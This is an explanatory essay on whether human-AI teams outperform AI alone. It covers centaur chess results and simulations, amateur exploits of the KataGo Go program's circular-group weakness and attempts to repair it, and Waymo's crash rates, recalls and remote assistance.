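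Engines also won some of the preliminary tournaments that decided who would reach the final. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, reports in *Freestyle tournament* that the engine Rybka clearly won the 2006 preliminary, running on an ordinary Pentium computer without human intervention. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that in 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in a preliminary field of 112. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the machine came only sixth in the final, which a team led by Rybka's author won. About 30 engines entered the third event, but none reached the final.

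Preparation may explain some of the difference between the preliminaries and the finals. Nickel (2014) writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs in these years had a larger advantage in round-robin tournaments, where everyone plays everyone, than in open ones where players learned their pairings at short notice. In a round robin, a person can study each opponent and choose openings to suit. If this preparation was the main advantage, much of the human contribution came before the game started.

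### Regan's comparison of move quality

Tournament results depend on luck and on who enters, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse games from all eight tournaments, and compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing alone in the same period. About half of the computer performances came from international computer championships, and the rest from long matches organised by the engine-testing group CEGT.

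Regan ranked the performances by how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish, and by average error, the average value lost per move according to Stockfish. Freestyle players clearly led in matching Stockfish's moves, with 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They did slightly worse than the computers in average error, mainly because the CEGT engines did so well.

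These results can differ because matching ignores the size of a mistake. A player who matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.2 pawns on each of the others has an average error of 0.06 pawns. A player who matches on only 60 moves but loses 0.1 pawns on each of the others has a lower average error, 0.04 pawns. Average error is therefore closer to what decides games, and the freestyle players had no lead on that measure.

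However, the CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. The extra time could account for some of the engines' accuracy. But Regan used entire freestyle tournaments, which engines had also entered alone, so some of the freestyle performances may have involved no person during the game.

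Regan was more worried about the engine used to evaluate the moves. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, which could have overrated the moves of the many freestyle teams that had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish 4 reduced this problem, because only an ancestor of it existed at the time of the tournaments. Stockfish usually spent less than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had, but Regan argues that this is enough to detect differences in overall quality.

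### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allowed a more direct comparison. Thirty invited players competed in a 29-round round robin, and before each round they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs and two always used an engine. The other 12 switched between the two, sometimes because they had other commitments that evening.

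Nickel gives the results of centaurs against engines after 18 rounds. The centaurs led by 53.5 points to 42.5:

| Centaurs' games | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against the engine Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against all other engines | 66 | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58% |
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

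The centaurs played White more often, which gave them an advantage because White moves first. Weighting the two colours equally lowers their score from 56% to about 54%. If the games were independent, that is roughly one and a half standard errors above an even score, so chance could plausibly explain the lead.

The results against Cryptic also suggest that hardware mattered. The centaurs only broke even against this private engine, which two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on powerful machines with 16 or 20 processor cores. Cryptic may also have been a better engine than most, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hardware. All the engines also had some human help, since they started from opening books that people had prepared.

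Nickel thought centaurs were better than engines alone at choosing promising strategies, often from the opening onwards. They could compare several engines, choose which positions to analyse for longer and aim for an opponent's known weaknesses. But they were slower, sometimes entered moves wrongly or misread the analysis, and could interrupt an engine before it found the key move. An engine playing alone also kept calculating throughout its opponent's turn.

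Anson Williams and a team of helpers, playing as Intagrand, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). But in another large freestyle tournament three years later, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third.

### Whether people still add anything

Engines are now far stronger than any person. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Stockfish's rating at about 3700 and the human record at 2882. Under the standard formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

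1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. With a gap of 818 points, that is less than one point in a hundred games. The figure is only a rough guide, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

Even so, a person can still judge some positions better than Stockfish. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the example of a fortress, a position where one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. A person can see that it is a draw, while Stockfish scores it as a win until the draw is close enough for its search to find. Stockfish's developers could probably fix this. According to a reply to the post, they accept changes only if Stockfish does at least as well in games against itself, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not been worth the extra complexity. This human advantage would win a centaur very few extra points.

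Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute because players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Edwards (2023), in *USA’S JON EDWARDS WINS THE ICCF WORLD CHAMPIONSHIP*, describes in detail what he thinks he added to his engines. He says engines plan poorly over the long term when the pawns are fixed in place, especially just after the opening. He therefore chose openings that led to such positions, made long-term plans and used engines to check them.

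In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight. Engines did not recommend it even after days of analysis. When he had them analyze a position further along the line, where White gives up a bishop, they evaluated it as winning for White. Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he could find the idea himself and direct the engines' search. Later engines may find the move unaided.

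Nickel's report on the 2014 tournament includes a game in which a centaur failed to do this. Several engines scored a winning queen check about the same as a drawish rook move, and the player trusted them and chose the rook move. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest the check. Stockfish took three minutes from the original position, but only about half a minute to find the key idea after Nickel entered the next few moves. A player who suspected that the check was good could have saved the engines a lot of time.

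Edwards's other evidence is harder to interpret. He denies that he won because he had the best computers, but he had two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He also says that Russian players finished near the bottom of a recent correspondence team event mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers. If he is right, hardware affects results considerably at this level.

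The results of Edwards's world championship final suggest that any human advantage was small. Seventeen players played 136 games, and only 17 of the games had a winner. One player, who had the fourth-highest rating in the field, lost 13 of those. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws. Edwards tied for first with three others, after two wins and 14 draws, and took the title on a tiebreak.

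Edwards says draws are common because the players are so skilled at working with engines. He challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish would match them to prove it. But wins like his against Lobanov cannot show that a person improves on an engine, because the opponent was also a person with an engine. Edwards may have improved on his engine's choices, or Lobanov may have steered his own engine into a bad line.

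A fair test would match an engine playing without human help against centaurs using the same engine, with equal hardware, equal time and the same number of games with White. Draws are so common that the test would need many games. If centaurs won 3.5% of the games, lost 1.5% and drew the rest, it would take about 500 games for their advantage to reach two standard errors, and correspondence games are slow.

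Better engines may also leave less for a person to fix. Silver and colleagues note that people believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, an engine that almost never loses makes few mistakes for a partner to correct. The centaur could still do better by leading opponents into mistakes, which Edwards says he tries to do.

### A simulated centaur

Because real games were scarce, Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a centaur. Maia, a neural network trained to imitate people's moves, took the human's place. They used a version rated about 1900, a strong amateur level. Its partner was Leela, a network that had learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Neither searched ahead. If they agreed on a move, the team played it. Otherwise a third program, called the manager, chose between their two moves.

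They first matched Maia with a version of Leela of similar strength and had the team play 1,000 games against Stockfish. A win counted as 1 and a draw as half a point:

| Player or manager | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with a stronger Stockfish as manager, shallow search | 0.4775 |
| Team with a stronger Stockfish as manager, best result | 0.501 |
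| Team with a trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Team with an oracle as manager | 0.799 |

Every manager in the table produced synergy, because the team did better than Maia alone, but choosing at random did not. The trained manager learned from the results of earlier games which partner to choose in which positions. It had no access to the moves they proposed, yet it did better than Stockfish, which had that access and was much stronger at chess.

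The probable reason is that Stockfish judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. A brilliant but difficult move is a poor choice if Maia and Leela cannot follow it up. It therefore helps a manager to know both the best move and what the team members can do. This supports Kasparov's distinction between playing well and using a machine well. Shoresh and Loewenstein also found signs that the trained manager had learned some chess. For example, it paid more attention to pieces under attack. They suspect that a person who knew no chess would fail as a centaur.

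They then made Leela stronger in three stages while leaving Maia unchanged, and strengthened the opponent to keep Leela's own score near one half. Stockfish and the trained manager still produced synergy at the first stage, but neither did at the next two. A person playing alongside Stockfish in an ordinary game today is in a situation closer to the later stages, though a correspondence player has far more time and can do more than choose between two moves.

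The oracle still had a large advantage at every stage, which suggests that even a much weaker partner sometimes has the better move. But it chose by playing out each option against an exact copy of the opponent, which no one can do in a real game. Two different engines would probably also gain from such a manager, so the oracle's score does not measure a specifically human contribution. The oracle rarely picked the weaker partner's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a few decisions account for most of the possible gain, and that the practical managers failed because they could not identify those decisions.

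## Go, where an amateur beat a superhuman program

Chess engines make few mistakes that a human partner could correct. But researchers found that some of the best Go programs make a mistake so reliably that a strong amateur can exploit it to beat them.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to control more territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

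*Learning to Play* (2026) describes how Go programs improved as their methods changed. Programs such as GNU Go relied on hand-coded rules of thumb and played at a medium amateur level. Programs such as MoGo sampled possible continuations and reached a strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined sampling with neural networks, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four of five games.

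David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search. Without search, it plays roughly like a weak professional, and it becomes superhuman when it examines more than about 128 positions per move.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

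These estimates of KataGo's strength come from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program began with random play and faced only frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo on any position, but they did not need access to the numbers inside its network.

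An attacker that began by playing randomly would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little about how to win. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more deeply.

The attacker's first successful method exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules, which count stones that human players would agree to remove, and the attacker won 99.9% of the games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and trained a new attacker.

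### The circular-group error

The new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones. The attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. It could have saved its ring of stones with a straightforward move at any time until move 189, but it didn't. In most of the games it lost, its estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture.

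Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The change broke the ring without altering the best moves or the safety of any group, and it barely affected the score. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information passes around the ring, so it evaluates the group as much safer than it is.

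The attacker won most of its games even when KataGo searched far more than it needed to be superhuman:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are less certain because they come from only 50 games each. Even so, more search is not a practical solution, because examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also looked at five games that KataGo had lost while examining a million positions per move. They returned to the last point in each game where it could still have won and let it examine a billion positions, but it chose a losing move in all five.

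### Why amateurs beat the attacker

The attacker plays Go badly apart from this trap. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily if the opponent saves the ring. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it both as Black and as White. The attacker played over 2,300 games on the Go server KGS, where its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a novice level.

In these games, the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, which put it at a disadvantage against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

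The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so a single scale of playing strength cannot describe all three results.

### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the American Go Association, and even top professionals normally cannot beat these programs.

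He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that other people ran and that was the strongest on KGS at the time. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* confirms that he had no further help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they examined 100,000 positions per move.

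Pelrine had to build the inner group, surround the ring and make the capture certain before the program responded, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other people have since used it against several leading programs.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with rings. He had prepared many of these positions by hand. Within months, the original attacker almost never beat new versions that used search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against a version from May 2023.

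In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity.

The other repair was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that this might lead KataGo to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

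They trained new attackers against the repaired programs. The table gives the win rates of the circular-group attacks, including the earlier results for comparison:

| Program under attack | Win rate at 4,096 positions per move | Win rate at 65,536 positions per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
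| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The repairs made attacks harder, but none came close to eliminating them. The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the repaired one. The transformer result is less striking than it looks because the program was only about as good as the best humans, and its attacker had used far more computing power in training. But the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, also won 2.5% of its games when the transformer examined 512 positions per move.

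Another attack, which does not involve rings, led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, after which the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it won less often when KataGo examined more.

Some of the ring attacks also looked new at first. In a reply to *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack on the transformer still relied on a circular group, as did another attack named for the many stones it leaves open to immediate capture.

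*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it was still vulnerable, though more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of circular positions. They suspect self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes. They think training against many more kinds of attack might work. Their tests stop at May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

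### Skill without the concept

Brooks warned against inferring broader competence from good performance, and KataGo shows that this can be a mistake even within one game. It failed to detect that a huge group was about to die, which we would expect any person who could beat every professional to notice.

The failed attempts to repair KataGo are stronger evidence than its original mistake that it does not learn Go the way people do. Tseng and colleagues found that their attackers used rings of different sizes, in different places, with different stones inside. People barely notice these differences, can defend against all the variants about equally well, and can explain the defence to a novice. KataGo learned to handle one variant and then lost to another. After more than a year of training on circular positions, it still lacked a general concept of the danger.

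People had already needed to fix other weaknesses in Go programs. A ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Go networks predict the outcome of ladders poorly because it depends on stones far away. Wu solved this in KataGo by adding a hand-written module that works out how ladders end.

People also have systematic blind spots in Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses AlphaGo's Move 37, a kind of move that human players had long overlooked. It went against centuries of conventional wisdom and led people to explore new strategies.

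Comparing KataGo with people is also unfair in one respect. The attacker played about a million games against copies of KataGo that could not learn from their defeats. Nobody can search for a human champion's weaknesses this way, so we don't know how many such a search would find. People may also share some weaknesses with machines. Tseng and colleagues note that researchers are still investigating whether the tiny changes to photographs that fool image classifiers also affect people. But a person who lost to the ring trick once would probably watch for it in the next game, while JBXKata005 lost to it repeatedly.

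All of this is weak evidence about general ability. KataGo was built only for Go, so a flaw in it cannot show that a general-purpose model has a similar one, or that every future method will. The repairs also kept self-play as the main form of training, so their failure does not rule out that a different approach could work.

### What the person added

Pelrine's wins were an unusual human-AI success, because he exploited a weakness that a machine had found, but played without the machine's help. Professionals and many other players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw.

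The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo without human help when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, so a person could add little. Pelrine's contribution was clearer against programs that the attacker had not trained on. The attacker won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine could apply the same idea to Leela Zero and adapt to its replies. Wang and colleagues do not give his win rate against Leela Zero, so it is unclear how much better he did.

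A person might also help as KataGo's partner. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if someone of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and consistently get a much better result. None of the programs they tested qualified, because an amateur could find the right defence almost every time. The person and the program make very different mistakes, which is necessary for synergy.

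But in this definition, an all-knowing observer decides when the person takes over. A real partner would have to recognise those moments, which is where the practical managers in the simulated chess team failed. Knowing about rings makes this easier, but whether it is worth having a partner still depends on the opponents. Suppose a partner could rescue every game that the May 2024 version of KataGo would lose to the attack, or 56% of them at the deeper search setting. Suppose also that the partner's unnecessary overrides lowered KataGo's win rate in all other games by one percentage point. If a fraction q of opponents use the attack, the partner helps on balance only when

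0.56q > 0.01(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 1.8%. Rings are very rare in normal play, so against ordinary opponents this partner would do more harm than good.

Once people understand a flaw, they may be able to program a check for it, as Wu did with ladders, so KataGo would not need a human partner to watch for it. A partner could help most while a flaw is still unknown, but knowing when to override the program is also hardest then.

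## Driving without a driver

A Go program receives the whole board and a complete list of legal moves, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. Driving is therefore a harder test of whether a machine can do a practical task without general ability. It is also relevant to whether human-AI teams beat AI alone, because companies have tried several ways of combining a person with a self-driving car.

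### Why driving seemed to need common sense

Driving resembles what Dreyfus called a non-formal problem, in which context determines what matters. Keeping to a lane and stopping at red lights are easy to state as rules, but a driver may come across a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Drivers also have to judge what other people are about to do, often from small cues such as a pedestrian's glance.

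*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes an incident outside Brooks's house in San Francisco. A delivery truck had stopped on a steep, narrow street, and its driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the side. An empty Waymo robotaxi came down the hill and tried to squeeze through. Brooks walked toward the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more. He thinks any human driver would have realised that the truck would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned around. The Waymo finally turned around, and Brooks infers that a remote employee had directed it.

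The 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gave one blogger's impression that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers. They had faster reflexes than people and did not get lost, but they coped badly with ice or animals running into the road.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Car and technology executives were much more optimistic at the time. Brooks reviewed twenty of their forecasts from around 2017. Eighteen gave dates of 2025 or earlier, and none of those had come true by the start of 2026.

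On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own predictions, most of which gave the earliest year he thought something could happen:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | 2021 | Services ran in San Francisco in 2023, but Brooks does not count them because remote staff helped |
| Similar services in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo runs in 15 metropolitan areas, with dedicated cars |
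| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not reached |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo had a similar service by the start of 2025, with remote staff |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not reached |

Forecasts of this kind are fairly safe, because only an early success can refute them. The 2032 forecast came closest to failing. Brooks admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like what he had described, eight years early. He did not count the forecast as a miss because people still helped the cars, and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

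But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks relaxed his definition to allow remote staff when he declared his 50-city forecast safe. If he relaxed it for the 2032 forecast too, the inflexible stopping places would be the only reason that forecast wasn't too pessimistic. He argued that Waymo would be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not grow fivefold in a year to reach 50. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas by November, so Waymo would only have to more than triple its coverage. That still seems unlikely, though one metropolitan area can contain several big cities.

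Other people declared the sceptics right too early. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* called them "ultimately validated" after a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian and authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. General Motors closed Cruise that December. But Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

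### How the car chooses what to do

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software compares the sensor readings with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signals to work out where the car is. It identifies nearby road users and predicts several paths each of them might take. A planner then weighs the car's options against these predictions. In simplified form, it chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost,

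Σ p(s) × C(a, s),

where s is one way the next few seconds might go, p(s) is its probability and C(a, s) is the cost of taking action a if it happens.

Suppose a self-driving car is behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked car. The software assigns a 98% chance to the cyclist riding straight on and a 2% chance to a swerve. Overtaking at speed carries a penalty of 0 if the cyclist rides straight on and 1,000 if the cyclist swerves, so its expected penalty is 20. Slowing down carries a penalty of 5 either way, so the self-driving car slows down. But if the software leaves out the possibility of a swerve, the same calculation favours overtaking. Common sense is largely knowing which possibilities to consider, and the formula does not provide that knowledge.

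Engineers train the prediction software on recorded traffic instead of listing every possibility by hand. They test it in simulation, where they can replay a real drive and change what a cyclist does. These methods help most with variations on situations that someone has recorded or imagined.

Companies also make the task easier by restricting where the cars drive, as Gigerenzer expected. Waymo aims for level 4 automation, in which no person has to take over as long as the car stays within a given area and the weather is suitable. If the car cannot continue, it should stop somewhere safe. Level 5 would remove the limits on area and weather, and Brooks notes that no company claims to have reached it.

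Most of this system is specific to driving, but general-purpose models have begun to contribute. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental model that is built on Google's Gemini and turns camera images directly into a planned path. It could process only a few images at a time and did not use lidar or radar. In 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Such a simulator can produce situations that Waymo's cars have not encountered on the road.

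### Crash rates

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
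| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo says there were 55 fewer than expected, which implies three crashes against a benchmark of 58. With numbers this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. A car can do less to prevent a front-to-rear crash when another driver hits it from behind.

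Waymo counted its own crashes using reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For the human benchmark, it used police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

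The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo defends this choice by saying that it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A sober, attentive driver would need an injury crash rate of about 18% of the average to match Waymo. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

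Another complication is that robotaxis often drive empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. If that holds elsewhere, a Waymo trip involves nearly twice as much driving as the same trip in a private car. The reduction in injury crashes per mile of passenger travel would then be about 64%. Waymo would add less driving if it replaced ordinary taxis, which also drive empty.

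Waymo produced this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but the crash reports and mileage are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same basic method at 56.7 million miles and was published in a peer-reviewed journal. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates still consider Waymo's data incomplete. The gap is too large for any of the corrections above to remove, so Waymo's cars are probably much safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate.

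Its rivals are too small for a similar comparison. Brooks reports that Tesla's service in Austin started in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October, but we can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage. At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox ran only in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

### Mistakes in unusual situations

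Self-driving cars with low crash rates can still behave strangely. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymos. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo changed the software and issued a recall in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the change. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

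Closed freeway lanes caused a similar problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

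On 5 November, three Waymos entered another construction zone. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

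Waymo also suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, two weeks after a recall over the same issue (SFist, 2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that happened after a Waymo had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. A person would normally assume that the officer's directions still applied.

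These failures look like a lack of common sense, because the cars don't seem to understand why they should stop. The failed repairs are stronger evidence of this than the first mistakes, as with KataGo. Someone who understood why lanes close would recognise a closure whether workers had marked it with cones, signs or police cars. But people also drive into floods and pass stopped school buses, and the incident counts don't show how often people do so over the same distance, so the counts are better evidence of how the cars fail than of whether they fail more often than people.

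Some mistakes may also be more serious. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, are examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### A driver who only watches

In many new cars, the software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. This is the most obvious way for a person and an AI to drive as a team. The two should make different mistakes, because the software reacts quickly and the driver has common sense.

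But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and they may get worse as the software improves. Suppose a driver has to take over from the software once every 1,000 miles and, when alert, succeeds 99% of the time. The team fails once every 100,000 miles. With better software, the driver has to take over only once every 10,000 miles, but has learned to trust the software and now succeeds only 80% of the time. The team fails once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

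The human and the AI can both fail, as they did in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, had been looking at her phone.

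One crash cannot show how supervision works on average. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, said in 2024 that there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That does not mean the same software would be safer without a driver. Most partly automated cars cannot handle every situation on a trip, so they would do much worse alone.

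Waymo still uses human supervisors in some places. After California's ban, it kept testing on freeways outside the state with trained specialists behind the wheel. Even an imperfect supervisor may be worth having when a car still makes serious mistakes, and a trained employee on a test drive is likely to pay more attention than a commuter.

### Staff who help from a distance

Waymo's passengers ride without a driver, but its cars can ask remote employees for help. According to Senator Markey's office, remote employees at such companies give approvals or clarifications when a car meets a confusing situation. Brooks gives the example of telling a car to ignore a missing green light because the power is out. The car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some Waymo staff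 can also move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, though the company told Congress in February 2026 that they had done this only in training. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* that Tesla was the only company that said it let remote staff control the car.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens, as the title of that article indicates. Brooks writes that people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo's staffing gives a rough check. The company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February, while its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent worked. If cars requested help every three miles, each agent would answer about 113 requests an hour, or one every 32 seconds. This is possible if most requests need only a quick confirmation,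 but longer interventions must be much rarer.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a person first. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about the outage so that they could proceed more decisively. The right answer was probably much the same at most of those junctions, so human confirmation delayed the cars without adding much information.

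Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that mistake won't trigger a request. The chess managers and KataGo's imagined partner faced the same problem, except that here the software has to determine when to involve the person.

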